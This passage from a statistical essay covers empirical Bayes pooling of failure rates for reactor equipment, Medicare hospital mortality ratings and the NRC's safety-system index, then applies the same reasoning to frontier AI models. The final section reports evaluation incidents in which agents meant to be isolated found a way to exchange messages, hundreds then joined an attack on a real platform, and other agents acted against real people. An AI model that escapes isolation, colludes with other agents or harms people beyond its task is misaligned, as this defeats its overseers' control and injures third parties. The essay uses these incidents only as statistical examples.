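| Gamma population | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Mixture, 5% outlier weight | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Log-Cauchy population | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

For the unit with ten times the average rate, the mixture and the log-Cauchy population do about as well as no pooling, while keeping most of the benefit of pooling for ordinary units. The mixture has some advantage here because the mean of its outlying group, 1.0, equals the bad unit's true rate. All the errors in the last column are large because no method can estimate this rate well from two years of data.

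For the unit with three times the average rate, the gamma population gives the smallest error, even though it underestimates the rate by more than half on average. The heavier-tailed populations have a smaller average underestimate, but they greatly overestimate the rate when the unit fails three or four times. The gamma population stops giving the smallest error when the true rate reaches a point between five and six times the average. A comparison on constructed data would therefore favour the gamma population if the outliers were built at three times the average rate, but not if they were built at ten times.

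## Comparisons on real plant records

An analyst can test estimation methods on real plants by estimating failure rates from early records and comparing the estimates with later records. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, did this with US reactor data for five kinds of equipment that can fail while running: accumulators, air handling units, chillers, motor-driven compressors and motor-driven pumps. They used nine methods to estimate each plant's failure rate from the years 1998 to 2000, and treated the plant's own failure rate over 2001 to 2015 as the true rate.

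### Which methods predicted best

Gribok and colleagues scored each method by its root-mean-square error across plants. The methods fell into three groups:

- The smallest errors came from a nonparametric empirical Bayes method, Stein's rule and the plain industry average, which is total failures divided by total operating hours.
- The plant's own record did less well, and so did three empirical Bayes methods, including gamma populations fitted by moment matching and by maximum likelihood.
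- Two noninformative priors, applied to each plant's own data, had the largest errors.

The best methods sometimes had about half the error of an estimate based only on the plant's own record. The most accurate was a method that Gribok had helped to develop. It uses the distribution of failure counts across plants to estimate the population of failure rates that could have produced it, without assuming a shape for that population. Very different populations can fit the same counts, so the method penalises jagged ones, and the analyst has to choose the strength of the penalty.

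The fitted gammas gave only middling results, which counts somewhat against the standard pooling model. A few plants with short records and high early rates may have widened the fitted population and so weakened the pooling, but the published results aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

The Jeffreys prior shows why the noninformative priors did poorly. It in effect adds half a failure to each plant's record. In the pump data, the average plant had about 98,000 pump-hours in the first three years, so half a failure adds 5.1 failures per million hours to its estimate. The industry average was only 5.9. One plant had 26,280 pump-hours and no failures, so its Jeffreys estimate was 19 per million hours. Its later rate was 7.6. Leaving an ordinary plant out of the pool can produce errors like this, as in the clean-year example.

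### Why the industry average did well

Gribok and colleagues had not expected the industry average to do so well, because a chi-square test had clearly rejected the hypothesis that all the plants shared one rate (p far below 0.01). The two results are compatible because, with enough plants, a test can detect differences that are small compared with the chance error in each plant's own record.

That chance error was large for the pumps. In slides for the same talk, Gribok and colleagues list 95 plants with 55 failures in 9.3 million hours, or about 0.6 failures per plant. For a plant with average exposure and an average rate, the standard error of the own-record estimate is 7.8 failures per million hours, which is more than the rate itself. The industry average should therefore predict better than a plant's own record unless the true rates have a standard deviation above roughly 7.8, or 1.3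 times their mean. Plants that varied much less than that would still fail the chi-square test. If the standard deviation equalled the mean, a group of this size would typically give a p-value of about 0.0003.

By the same arithmetic, the industry average has a smaller expected error than the plant's own record for a plant with average exposure and a true failure rate between about 1.7 and 20 per million hours. The upper end is 3.4 times the industry average. For a plant with a rate of 30, the industry average would be the worse estimate, understating the rate by a factor of five.

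The slides print the records of five plants. The next table uses each plant's early record, and then the industry average, to predict its number of later failures:

| Plant | Failures, 1998–2000 | Later failures predicted from own record | Later failures predicted from industry average | Actual failures, 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
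| 94 | 5 | 27 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 18 | 4.8 | 4 |

The industry average was closer for four of the five. Plant 94 is the most interesting because it looked like an outlier. It had five failures when one was expected at the industry average rate. The chance of at least five at that rate is about 0.4%, though the p-value is 0.35 after a Bonferroni correction for 95 plants. Over the next 15 years, its failure rate was only about 30% above the industry's.

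The five early failures may have been mostly bad luck, in which case pooling was right. Or the pumps may have been in poor condition until the operator repaired them, in which case the industry average would have hidden a bad plant for three years and still scored well in this test. A held-out test can't distinguish the two, because it measures how well a method predicts the later period.

### What the error score conceals

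The total error fell although many individual estimates got worse, as the theory of Stein's rule allows. Gribok and colleagues counted the plants for which their best method had a larger error than the plant's own record:

| Component | Plants | Plants where own record was better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| Air handling units | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Chillers | 22 | 3 | 14% |
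| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 | 33% |
| All cases | 218 | 75 | 34% |

They conclude that pooling improves accuracy across the industry but not necessarily for every plant, and they warn that the loss can be particularly severe for a plant with an unusually high failure rate. They advise anyone interested in a single plant to look at all the available methods.

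That warning agrees with the theory, but these counts do little to support it. They show how many plants got a worse estimate from pooling but not how much worse, and many of those plants were probably very good ones. In one slide's slightly different count for pumps, the plant's own record was better at 38 plants, only 13 of which had nonzero rates. At the other 25, pooling almost certainly did worse by raising an estimate of zero, which few safety analysts would count as harm. Plant 3 in the table above, for example, had no failures in either period, so its own record had zero error and any pooled estimate had to be worse.

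Such cases were more common partly because the industry's pump failure rate fell from 5.9 per million hours in the first period to 3.3 in the second, a drop much too large to be chance. Estimates based on the first period were therefore too high on average for the second, which made zero look like a better guess than it would have been at a steady rate.

The "true" rates were also imprecise. The second period had 168 failures, or fewer than two per plant. A plant with the average rate and average exposure would have had a 17% chance of no failures in those 15 years, which would make its "true" rate zero. If the later failures are independent of the earlier ones, this noise adds the same expected amount to every method's squared error. The ranking of the methods is therefore fairly reliable, but the tally of which plants gained and which lost is much less reliable.

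To measure the harm to outlying plants, an analyst would have to report the error separately for plants with high early rates and state whether the estimates were too high or too low. The average error over all 99 plants could fall even if the pooled estimates for the worst three or four were dangerously low.

Other studies of plant data also support pooling when it is judged by total error. Hill, Heger and Koen (1984), in *Application of Stein and related parametric empirical Bayes estimators*, derived an estimator for Poisson rates with unequal exposures and tried it on a US database of nuclear equipment failures. Their theory and simulations showed that it could do significantly better than estimates from each unit's own record, provided the errors for the individual units can be combined in one loss function.

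*Empirical Bayes Methodology for Estimating Equipment Failure Rates* (2008), by Hutchison, Quigley and colleagues from the manufacturer ALSTOM Power and the University of Strathclyde, applied empirical Bayes to power station records and found that it could give more accurate estimates than standard methods. A later journal article on the reactor work, *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques*, adds simulated data. The nonparametric method again had the smallest total squared error, and the improvement was again not uniform.

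### Feedwater losses under three populations

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh had earlier analysed three sets of operating records with gamma, lognormal and log-Student populations. The sets covered the aircraft air conditioners, losses of feedwater flow at 30 nuclear systems, and pump failures at Farley 1, a US reactor. Their comparison shows how much the choice of population changes the estimates, but not which estimates were best, because they had no later records to check against.

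The feedwater data contain 364 losses in 131 years of operation. One system had no losses in eight years, while the worst had 35 in five. All three populations reduced the worst system's estimate by nearly the same small amount. The results differed more for the system with no losses. The lognormal raised that system's estimate the most, and the log-Student tended to give it lower upper limits than the other two.

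The exposure of each system affected its estimate more than the shape of the population did. Two systems near the middle of the group had similar rates, one with three losses in a year and the other with 13 in four years. The estimate for the system with the shorter record moved about twice as far towards the centre.

Moment matching on the 30 records gives a gamma population with a = 2.7 and b = 0.89 years. The worst system's estimate falls only from 7.0 losses a year to 6.4, because the imaginary record that this population adds is shorter than any of the real ones.

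These results are the basis for Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh's view that a gamma population may be "relatively harmless". Their data support this view for units with many failures. The unit with the highest rate had 30 failures in the aircraft data, 35 in the feedwater data and 22 in the pump data. None of the three sets has a worst unit with only two or three failures, the case where estimates from the different populations differed most in the constructed comparisons.

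### Pumps on different duty

The Farley records cover the pumps in ten systems:

| System | Failures | Exposure (thousand hours) | Failures per thousand hours | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94.3 | 0.05 | Continuous |
| 2 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.06 | Intermittent or standby |
| 3 | 5 | 62.9 | 0.08 | Continuous |
| 4 | 14 | 125.8 | 0.11 | Continuous |
| 5 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.57 | Intermittent or standby |
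| 6 | 19 | 31.4 | 0.60 | Continuous |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Intermittent or standby |
| 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Intermittent or standby |
| 9 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.91 | Intermittent or standby |
| 10 | 22 | 10.5 | 2.10 | Intermittent or standby |

The highest rate is about 40 times the lowest. The three populations again give similar estimates, because the fitted spread is so wide that they hardly pool the longer records. Moment matching gives b = 2,050 hours, and system 10's estimate falls from 2.10 to 1.88.

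Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suspected that the pumps were not alike. They found that the four with the most operating experience ran continuously, while the other six ran intermittently or stood by and generally failed more often. When they fitted the two groups separately, the confidence regions for each group's centre and spread became smaller and only partly overlapped.

System 10 looks less extreme when the pumps are split by duty. Its failure rate is 15 times the combined rate of the continuous pumps (0.14 per thousand hours) but only 2.3 times that of the standby group (0.90 per thousand hours). An analyst who pooled it with the continuous pumps would have seen an extreme outlier, even though much of the difference came from its duty. A heavy-tailed population would have kept its estimate from being pulled too far toward the continuous pumps' rate, but it would not have revealed the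 cause or given a sensible prediction for the next standby pump.

Duty doesn't explain all the differences in failure rate, however. System 6 had 19 failures, but would have had about three at the combined rate of the other three continuous systems. System 2 had only one failure, where the rate of the other five standby systems would have given it about 24. Neither system stood out in the full group of ten, because both had rates within the range of the others. Sorting units by a known cause can therefore expose outliers as well as remove them, so an analyst should repeat the outlier tests after sorting.

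### The Nordic and German models on the same data

The feedwater and pump estimates agreed across populations partly because there were so many failures. A comparison of the Nordic and German approaches shows what can happen with fewer failures. The Nordic T-Book uses a gamma population. ZEDB, the main German database of events at nuclear plants, supports both gamma and lognormal but recommends the lognormal.

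Bunea and colleagues wrote their own program for both kinds of population and compared it with ZEDB's results on three small data sets. The table gives the median estimate for one plant in each set, in failures per million hours:

| Data set | Gamma, Delft program | Gamma, ZEDB | Lognormal, Delft program | Lognormal, ZEDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plants, 18 failures in 288,000 hours | 85 | 70 | 61 | 59 |
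| 6 plants, 4 failures in 54,000 hours | 143 | 172 | 77 | 77 |
| 3 plants, 1 failure in 17,000 hours | 212 | 258 | 69 | 62 |

The gamma median is 20% to 40% above the lognormal median with 12 plants, and three to four times the lognormal median with three plants and a single failure. In the smallest data set, the upper limit (95th percentile) from the Delft program is 665 under the gamma and 250 under the lognormal, so a regulator with a limit of 500 would reach opposite conclusions about the same plant depending on the distribution used.

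The hyperprior can matter just as much. Bunea and colleagues tried four versions of Jeffreys' rule for the lognormal's parameters. All four are meant to be noninformative, and they differ in the quantities the analyst applies the rule to. The resulting medians ranged from 55 to 61 for the 12 plants, but from 20 to 77 for the six plants, an almost fourfold difference.

Even the two programs disagreed about the gamma population, and a likely reason is that they searched different parameter ranges. For the 12 plants, the Delft program considered values of b from 50 to 5,000 hours, and ZEDB considered 582 to 232,219. With 24,000 hours of exposure at each plant, the weight on the population mean could not exceed 17% under the Delft limits but could reach 91% under ZEDB's. The 95th percentile for the plant of interest was 206 per million hours in the Delft program and 130 in ZEDB. The search range,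 which few users would think to question, can thus determine how far an unusual plant's estimate can differ from the group's.

Vaurio and Jänkälä, in *Evaluation and Comparison of Estimation Methods for Failure Rates and Probabilities* (2004), recount that Eduard Hofer and colleagues had run into the same problem, finding that the results of two-stage methods were sensitive to the order and ranges of integration. In the limit, the methods treated the plants as identical. This follows from the ridge in the gamma likelihood described earlier. The population narrows towards a single rate farther along the ridge, so a wider search can give more weight to populations in which no plant differs from the rest. This is the worst possible error for an outlying plant, as the group of ten showed.

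For the 12 plants, Bunea and colleagues found that the likelihood for the lognormal population has a clear peak, and that enlarging the search range around it made effectively no difference to the results. They count this as a significant argument for the lognormal. With only three plants, however, the peak disappeared and the likelihood was concentrated near zero spread between plants.

Vaurio's moment-matching method avoids the search. Vaurio and Jänkälä consider this a practical advantage, because a realistic risk assessment may involve hundreds of components, and two-stage methods need a numerical integration over several dimensions for each one. Bunea and colleagues agree that the method is simple and elegant, and that its estimate approaches the plant's own rate as the record grows. But it can't be used with only two plants, or when no plant has had a failure.

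## Pooled estimates in hospital and reactor oversight

The choice of population has practical consequences when an agency acts on the estimates. In the United States, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has used pooled estimates to rate hospitals, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them to look for deteriorating safety equipment at nuclear plants. The results show which hospitals and plants the agencies flagged or passed over, and what critics or the agencies' own staff wanted to change. They cannot show how accurate the estimate was for any one hospital or plant, because nobody knows the true rates.

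### Small hospitals that looked average

Medicare's Hospital Compare website published death rates for individual hospitals. For heart attacks, it counted deaths within 30 days of admission, which happen to about 15% of patients nationally. Some hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so their raw rates are very unstable. Medicare therefore pooled the hospitals, using a model in which a patient's probability of death p depends on both the patient and the hospital:

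log[p/(1 − p)] = hospital effect + patient effect

The patient effect covers age, earlier heart attacks and other risk factors. The hospital effects all come from one normal population distribution for the whole country. A small hospital has little data of its own, so the model shrinks its effect almost to the national mean.

This would be reasonable if small and large hospitals were exchangeable, but researchers had repeatedly found higher death rates at hospitals with few patients, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) used Medicare claims for 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals to compare the model's results with adjusted death rates from an ordinary logistic regression. They concluded that the model underestimated how poorly low-volume hospitals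 typically performed.

Two of the same researchers, Silber and Rosenbaum, later worked with George, Ročková and others to analyze 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals, admitted between July 2009 and December 2011. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) reported that raw death rates fell steadily as hospital volume rose. But when the researchers fitted Medicare's model, the estimated hospital effects showed no relation to volume. In the model, sicker patients accounted for almost all of the extra deaths at small hospitals.

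Data from a single small hospital could not have revealed the error. Suppose the true death rate at small hospitals is five percentage points higher than the model's estimate of 22%. A hospital with 23 patients would then have about one extra death, which is within the usual chance variation of about two. Among 1,302 patients at many such hospitals, there would be about 65 extra deaths, more than four times the chance variation. George and colleagues therefore recommend adding up a model's individual predictions and checking the totals for classes of hospitals.

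Their simplest correction lets the centre of the population depend on the number of heart attack patients the hospital treats in three years:

mean hospital effect = γ₀ + γ₁ log(volume + 1)

A small hospital's estimate then shrinks towards the level of other small hospitals. The fitted γ₁ was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. For the same patient, the odds of death would therefore be about 37% higher at a typical hospital with 23 cases than at one with 467. A patient with a 15% risk at the larger hospital would have about a 19% risk at the smaller one.

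A more flexible version also let the spread of the hospital effects depend on volume, and the variance among hospitals with 1,000 cases was about a third of the variance among the smallest. Medicare's model therefore had the wrong centre for small hospitals and probably too narrow a spread, which would have shrunk their estimates too strongly.

To test these models, George and colleagues fitted them to the first two years of data and predicted deaths in the last six months. Making the mean depend on volume raised the predicted probability of the later data by a factor of e^27.5, or about 900 billion. Their best model, which also included nurse and resident staffing and the hospital's ability to perform heart procedures, raised it by a factor of e^38. These factors are large partly because they combine the outcomes of about 75,000 patients. On average, the first improvement raised the probability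 of each patient's outcome by about 0.04%. The test gives strong evidence about small hospitals as a group but very little about any particular one.

George and colleagues also matched each of the 1,302 later patients at 747 low-volume hospitals with five similar patients at high-volume hospitals, and compared how well the models predicted the difference in deaths. Some did much better than others. Matching was necessary because the low-volume patients were 84 years old on average, compared with 78 at the high-volume hospitals. Neither the matching nor the models can adjust for illnesses that the claims do not record, and George and colleagues do not claim that low volume causes the extra deaths.

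### Whether size should count against a hospital

Shrinking towards hospitals of similar size is unfair in a different way. A good small hospital's estimate would be pulled towards a worse average because it has too few patients to show that it is better. Patients choosing between hospitals might still want that estimate, because it is the best guess available, but a hospital facing a penalty could reasonably object that its rating depended mostly on its size.

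Medicare asked the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies to review such questions. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) was the resulting white paper. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, the paper's aim was to compare each hospital's results with those expected if the same patients had received care that "matched the national norm".

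That aim is a good reason to leave size out of the standard of comparison. If Medicare compared small hospitals only with one another, deaths that better care could have prevented would no longer count against them. But Medicare could shrink a small hospital's estimate towards those of similar hospitals and then compare the result with the national norm, so the aim is not a reason to shrink every estimate towards the national mean. According to *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020), the white paper cited Silber and colleagues' work and advised Medicare to consider its shrinkage targets.

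The two sides agreed that volume and mortality were linked. Sharon-Lise Normand, one of the white paper's authors, and Harlan Krumholz, who had led the proposal for Medicare's model, both worked on *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010). The study covered about 735,000 hospital stays for heart attack, 1.3 million for heart failure and 1.4 million for pneumonia. Higher volume was associated with lower mortality for all three conditions. Ross and colleagues also looked for thresholds above which more patients brought no further improvement.

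Medicare reports the estimates using *indirect standardisation*, which compares the predicted deaths among a hospital's own patients with the deaths predicted for those same patients at a typical hospital. George and colleagues found that this method adjusts poorly for differences between patients and understates mortality at low-volume hospitals. They recommend *direct standardisation*, which predicts how one common set of patients would fare at each hospital.

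In 2020, ten years after Silber and colleagues' paper, Medicare still pulled its estimates for small hospitals towards the average, as *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* describes.

### Extreme hospitals and hospitals outside the population

Medicare's model was wrong about a whole class of hospitals. An analyst looking for a single bad hospital must also decide what counts as unusual. In *A hierarchical modelling framework for identifying unusual performance in health care providers*, Ohlssen, Sharples and Spiegelhalter (2007) draw the same distinction as Marshall and Spiegelhalter, between "extreme" hospitals in the tail of the population and "divergent" ones outside it.

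Every group has a worst member, so the analyst should ask whether a suspect hospital is worse than the worst one expected in a group of that size from the population. With the running example's gamma population (a = 2, b = 20 years), the highest true rate has a median of 0.22 failures a year among ten units, 0.35 among 100 and 0.48 among 1,000. In a group of 100, a true rate of 0.35 is therefore extreme but unsurprising, while a unit with a rate of 1.0 almost certainly comes from a different population.

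A conflict p-value tests whether a unit diverges from the population. A pooled estimate can identify an extreme unit, provided that the unit belongs to the population. A regulator needs to find both divergent and extreme units, because an extreme hospital's patients are at higher risk whether or not the hospital fits the model. Ohlssen and colleagues recommend an exploratory search for unusual providers, then a detailed model that is robust to possible outliers, and finally a test to confirm that the performance is unusual.

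Neither question would necessarily have revealed Medicare's problem. When hundreds of small hospitals are somewhat worse than the rest, each can look ordinary within the national population, so the analyst has to compare the small hospitals as a group with the rest.

### An index for reactor safety systems

The NRC's Mitigating Systems Performance Index covers equipment meant to keep an accident from damaging the reactor core, such as emergency generators and backup cooling pumps. The NRC tried the index at 20 reactors in 2002 and 2003 and has used it across the industry since 2006. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) explains the design and the trial. Atwood and Youngblood, who also developed the mixture priors for monitoring plant equipment, are among its authors.

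The index estimates how much recent performance has changed a plant's *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. The part that comes from failures is

sum over components of B × (current failure probability − industry baseline)

B is the increase in core damage frequency per unit increase in the component's failure probability, calculated with the plant's own risk model. A second part adds the effect of time out of service. If the total exceeds one in a million per year, the system's rating changes from green to white and the regulator gives it extra attention. The thresholds for yellow and red are ten and a hundred times higher.

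The current failure probability is a pooled estimate. After x failures in D demands over the last three years, it is

(a + x)/(a + b + D)

For turbine-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system, a is 0.485 and b is 53.3, so the industry mean is 0.009. One such pump, at the Millstone 2 reactor in Connecticut, failed once in 52 starts, which gives a failure probability of 0.019. The formula shrinks this to 0.014, about halfway to the industry mean. The NRC starts again from the same prior for every three-year window because it wants to detect changes, which older records could hide.

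### How the NRC chose the prior

In a 2002 report, the NRC sought indicators that detect declining performance without mistaking normal variation for decline. It compared three ways of estimating a component's current failure probability. Estimates from the plant's own record gave too many false alarms because a few chance failures could make a healthy component look bad. An "industry" prior, based on how long-run average rates varied between plants, could miss real declines because it gave too little probability to large deviations.

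The NRC chose the constrained noninformative prior, which keeps the industry mean but assumes less about the spread. It judged this the best available compromise, though the prior still responds slowly to a very bad component. In effect, the NRC rejected the usual pooled population, which is fitted to long-run averages and describes how plants usually differ. A plant whose equipment has recently deteriorated may be much worse than any of those averages.

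The NRC's analysts thought a mixture prior looked more promising, but to use one they would first have had to agree on how to define good and degraded performance for each type of component, and on how common degradation is. Most of the available data had not been collected for that purpose, so the NRC left the mixture prior for later research.

The industry mean also needed correcting. The draft index was supposed to use failure rates from 1995 to 1997, but most of its figures came from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, when rates were two to four times higher. For the trial plants, the old figures predicted 177 failures over three years and the newer ones predicted 84, while the actual number was 72. With the old baseline, a plant could have had twice as many failures as its peers and still looked normal.

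### False alarms and the cap on single failures

For some important components, one failure more than expected was enough to turn the rating white. The NRC estimated that between 17% and 24% of systems had at least one such component. It therefore proposed a "frontstop", which limits the most serious single failure's contribution to half the white threshold. In the NRC's example, a feedwater pump's failure to start raises the index to 4.3 per million years. With the cap, the index is 0.8 and the system stays green. A second failure of the same kind would turn it white.

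The NRC simulated the finished index for plants at baseline performance. About 2.9% of the indicators were white, compared with 4.4% without the cap. Each plant has five indicators, so if they were independent, a plant would have about a 13% chance of at least one white rating at any time.

This false-alarm rate is approximate. The simulation drew each component's true failure probability from the constrained prior, which gives about 2.5% of components a rate more than five times the industry mean. Some of the simulated white ratings may therefore have been correct. The calculation also assumes that the prior describes real components accurately, which an independent check would need to test.

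### A limit on the number of failures

The opposite problem arose where a component had little weight in the plant's risk model. In about 11% of the trial systems, every component would have needed more than 20 failures to turn the rating white. The NRC's staff thought so many failures could indicate a wider maintenance problem that the risk model did not capture. They proposed a "backstop", a number of failures that turns the rating white regardless of the index.

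To set it, they collected 2,388 estimates of component failure rates from individual plants and divided each by its industry mean. They called a rate degraded if it was more than five times the mean, which applied to 30 of the estimates, or 1.3%. The backstop is the smallest number of failures for which the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% and no more than 5% of alarms are false. The results closely followed a straight line:

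backstop = 4.65 × (failures expected in three years) + 4.2

Both criteria limit false alarms, and neither limits missed detections. If failures follow a Poisson distribution, the miss rate can be calculated from the formula. The table shows how often a group of similar components would reach its backstop:

| Failures expected at the industry rate | Backstop | Chance of reaching it at 5 times that rate | Chance at 10 times that rate |
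|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4% | 24% |
| 1 | 9 | 7% | 67% |
| 2 | 14 | 14% | 93% |

The backstop would therefore almost never detect components that only just count as degraded. The index itself may detect them if they affect the plant's risk enough. In about a third of the trial systems, however, every type of component would reach its backstop before its failures alone turned the index white, so detection in those systems depends mainly on the backstop.

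The estimate that 1.3% of rates are degraded is also uncertain. The 2,388 values were empirical Bayes estimates, already shrunk towards the industry mean, so they probably vary less than the true rates. NRC staff saw no sign that plants with high rates in one three-year period also had high rates in the next. This may mean that most of the high estimates were bad luck, or that operators usually fixed the problems. In either case, a past outlier may not be one now.

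### Where the index and the inspectors disagreed

The NRC compared the index with its separate process for rating the seriousness of inspection findings, using 77 component failures at the trial plants between 2000 and 2002. With the cap on single failures, two of the failures produced a white rating on the index. The inspection process also gave two white findings, but for different plants:

| Plant and equipment | Failures | Failures expected | Index rating | Inspection finding |
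|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood 1, diesel-driven pump | 3 | about 1 | White | Green |
| Hope Creek, injection valves | 3 | far below 1 | White | None |
| Millstone 2, turbine-driven pump | 1 | 0.5 | Green | White |
| Salem 1, emergency generators | 4 | 2.3 | Green | White |
| San Onofre 2, salt-water pumps | 6 | about 0.6 | Green | None |

(The expected figure for San Onofre 2 is inferred from its backstop of seven.)

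Some disagreement was likely because the inspection process rates the risk from one event, taking into account how long the equipment may have been unable to work, while the index averages performance over three years. Millstone 2's single pump failure was consistent with an ordinary pump, but the pump might have been unable to work for weeks before anyone noticed.

Salem 1 is a harder case for the index. Its emergency generators failed four times in one quarter, and without the cap the index would have been almost three times the white threshold. The NRC's staff describe the capped result as "near-white" and note that one more failure would have changed the rating. They had also studied a backstop of about four failures in six months, which Salem 1 would have reached, but they made no recommendation on whether to adopt it.

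At San Onofre 2, the pumps failed about ten times as often as expected, yet the index was slightly better than baseline. This was partly due to shrinkage. The prior for a running pump is equivalent to half a failure in 100,000 hours, so for two pumps running continuously for three years, about two thirds of the weight would be on the industry mean. The pumps also had little weight in the risk model, and the system had been out of service less than usual. If further failures had raised the index at the same rate as earlier ones, it would have taken about 50 more to turn it white, but only one with the backstop.

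The NRC concluded that the index consistently measured overall system performance better than the older indicators, which counted only time out of service. That seems fair, since all the older indicators' white ratings depended on rough assumptions about how long failed equipment had gone unnoticed. The claim that the index also minimizes false alarms and misses is harder to support, because for these plants it depends on the staff's explanations of individual cases, and nobody knows how many systems rated green had deteriorated.

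## Pooling evidence across frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of companies build them, and a successor usually follows within months. An analyst estimating how often a new model will cause a serious incident has even fewer failures to count than a plant analyst, so she may want to also use the records of earlier models and competitors' models. Each unit is then an AI model, and its exposure is the number of tasks it has carried out. Pooling these records assumes that the models' true incident rates come from one population.

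### How far apart the leading models are

Incident rates are unknown, but some ordinary error rates are easy to measure. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the independent firm Artificial Analysis (2025) designed, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" covers the questions that a model could not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm reported these rates in October and November 2026:

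| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The mean is 31%, which does not describe any of the four models. A beta population fitted to them by moment matching has parameters of about 0.57 and 1.26. These sum to 1.8, so the population has less weight than two test questions would. If a fifth model were asked ten questions and answered none correctly, its own record would have 85% of the weight. Fitting a population to units this different does little harm because it results in almost no pooling. Pooling is dangerous when an analyst assumes in advance that the models are alike.

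Part of the spread may come from the test settings, since the first two models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The hallucination rate also measures reliability, not catastrophic risk. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would worry about or rely on. Still, the figures show that leading models can differ fifteenfold in a failure rate, so it is hard to assume that their rates of rarer failures are similar.

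### A population that keeps moving

Pump failure rates at US reactors changed over the years, but frontier models change much faster. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how quickly its models were improving. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates, which are public. On well-specified tasks, the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's capability index gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes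 other developers' models.

These estimates describe capability, and nobody knows how incident rates change with it. Rates could rise because models can do more damage, or fall because developers learn to prevent failures. Either way, old records lose relevance faster when models change faster. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each with the same exposure, and an analyst decides that a year of progress at the old pace halves a record's weight. She would multiply the failures and exposure of last year's model by 1/2, those of the model before it by 1/4, and so on, so all the predecessors together would count as one full record. At twice the pace, the factors would be 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and the predecessors together would count as a third of a record.

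A regression of incident rates on capability, of the kind Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suggested for pumps, would handle a steady trend better than discounting. But a new frontier model is usually more capable than any in the data, so the regression has to extrapolate to the one model the analyst cares about. It would also miss a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone could support the view that progress was steady apart from one jump at Anthropic's Mythos. He was always sceptical of that view, and adding unreleased models to the data rules it out for him. An analyst outside the company cannot make that correction because her pool lacks the most capable models.

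The unit of exposure also changes between models. According to Understanding AI, METR's tests found that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours, about 180 times as long. If Claude Opus 4.6 works unsupervised for hours on most of its tasks, a million of them are hardly the same exposure as a million of GPT-4's.

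### One incident or 700

The Poisson formula assumes that failures arrive independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case where they clearly did not. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in an evaluation of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

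An analyst could record this as 700 failures or as one. The standard error of the rate would be 4% of its value with 700 independent failures and 100% with one. The truth is much closer to one, because a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. By the usual formula, n correlated observations give as much information about an average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 agents give about as much information as ten independent ones.

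The same evaluation ran several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, which causes a second problem for pooling. The two-stage calculation assumes that each unit's count depends only on its own true rate, apart from chance. But one model's agents could draw in another's, and all of them communicated through the shared software they used to install packages. Many also had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Shared causes like these raise several models' counts at once. A pooled fit would then estimate a high mean and little spread for the population, and would give high estimates to models that were never run on the faulty test.

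The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its own tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector and notes that the circumstances differed. Some of the failures may therefore have separate causes, and an analyst needs to know the causes as well as the counts to tell how many failures are independent.

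### Records that leave failures out

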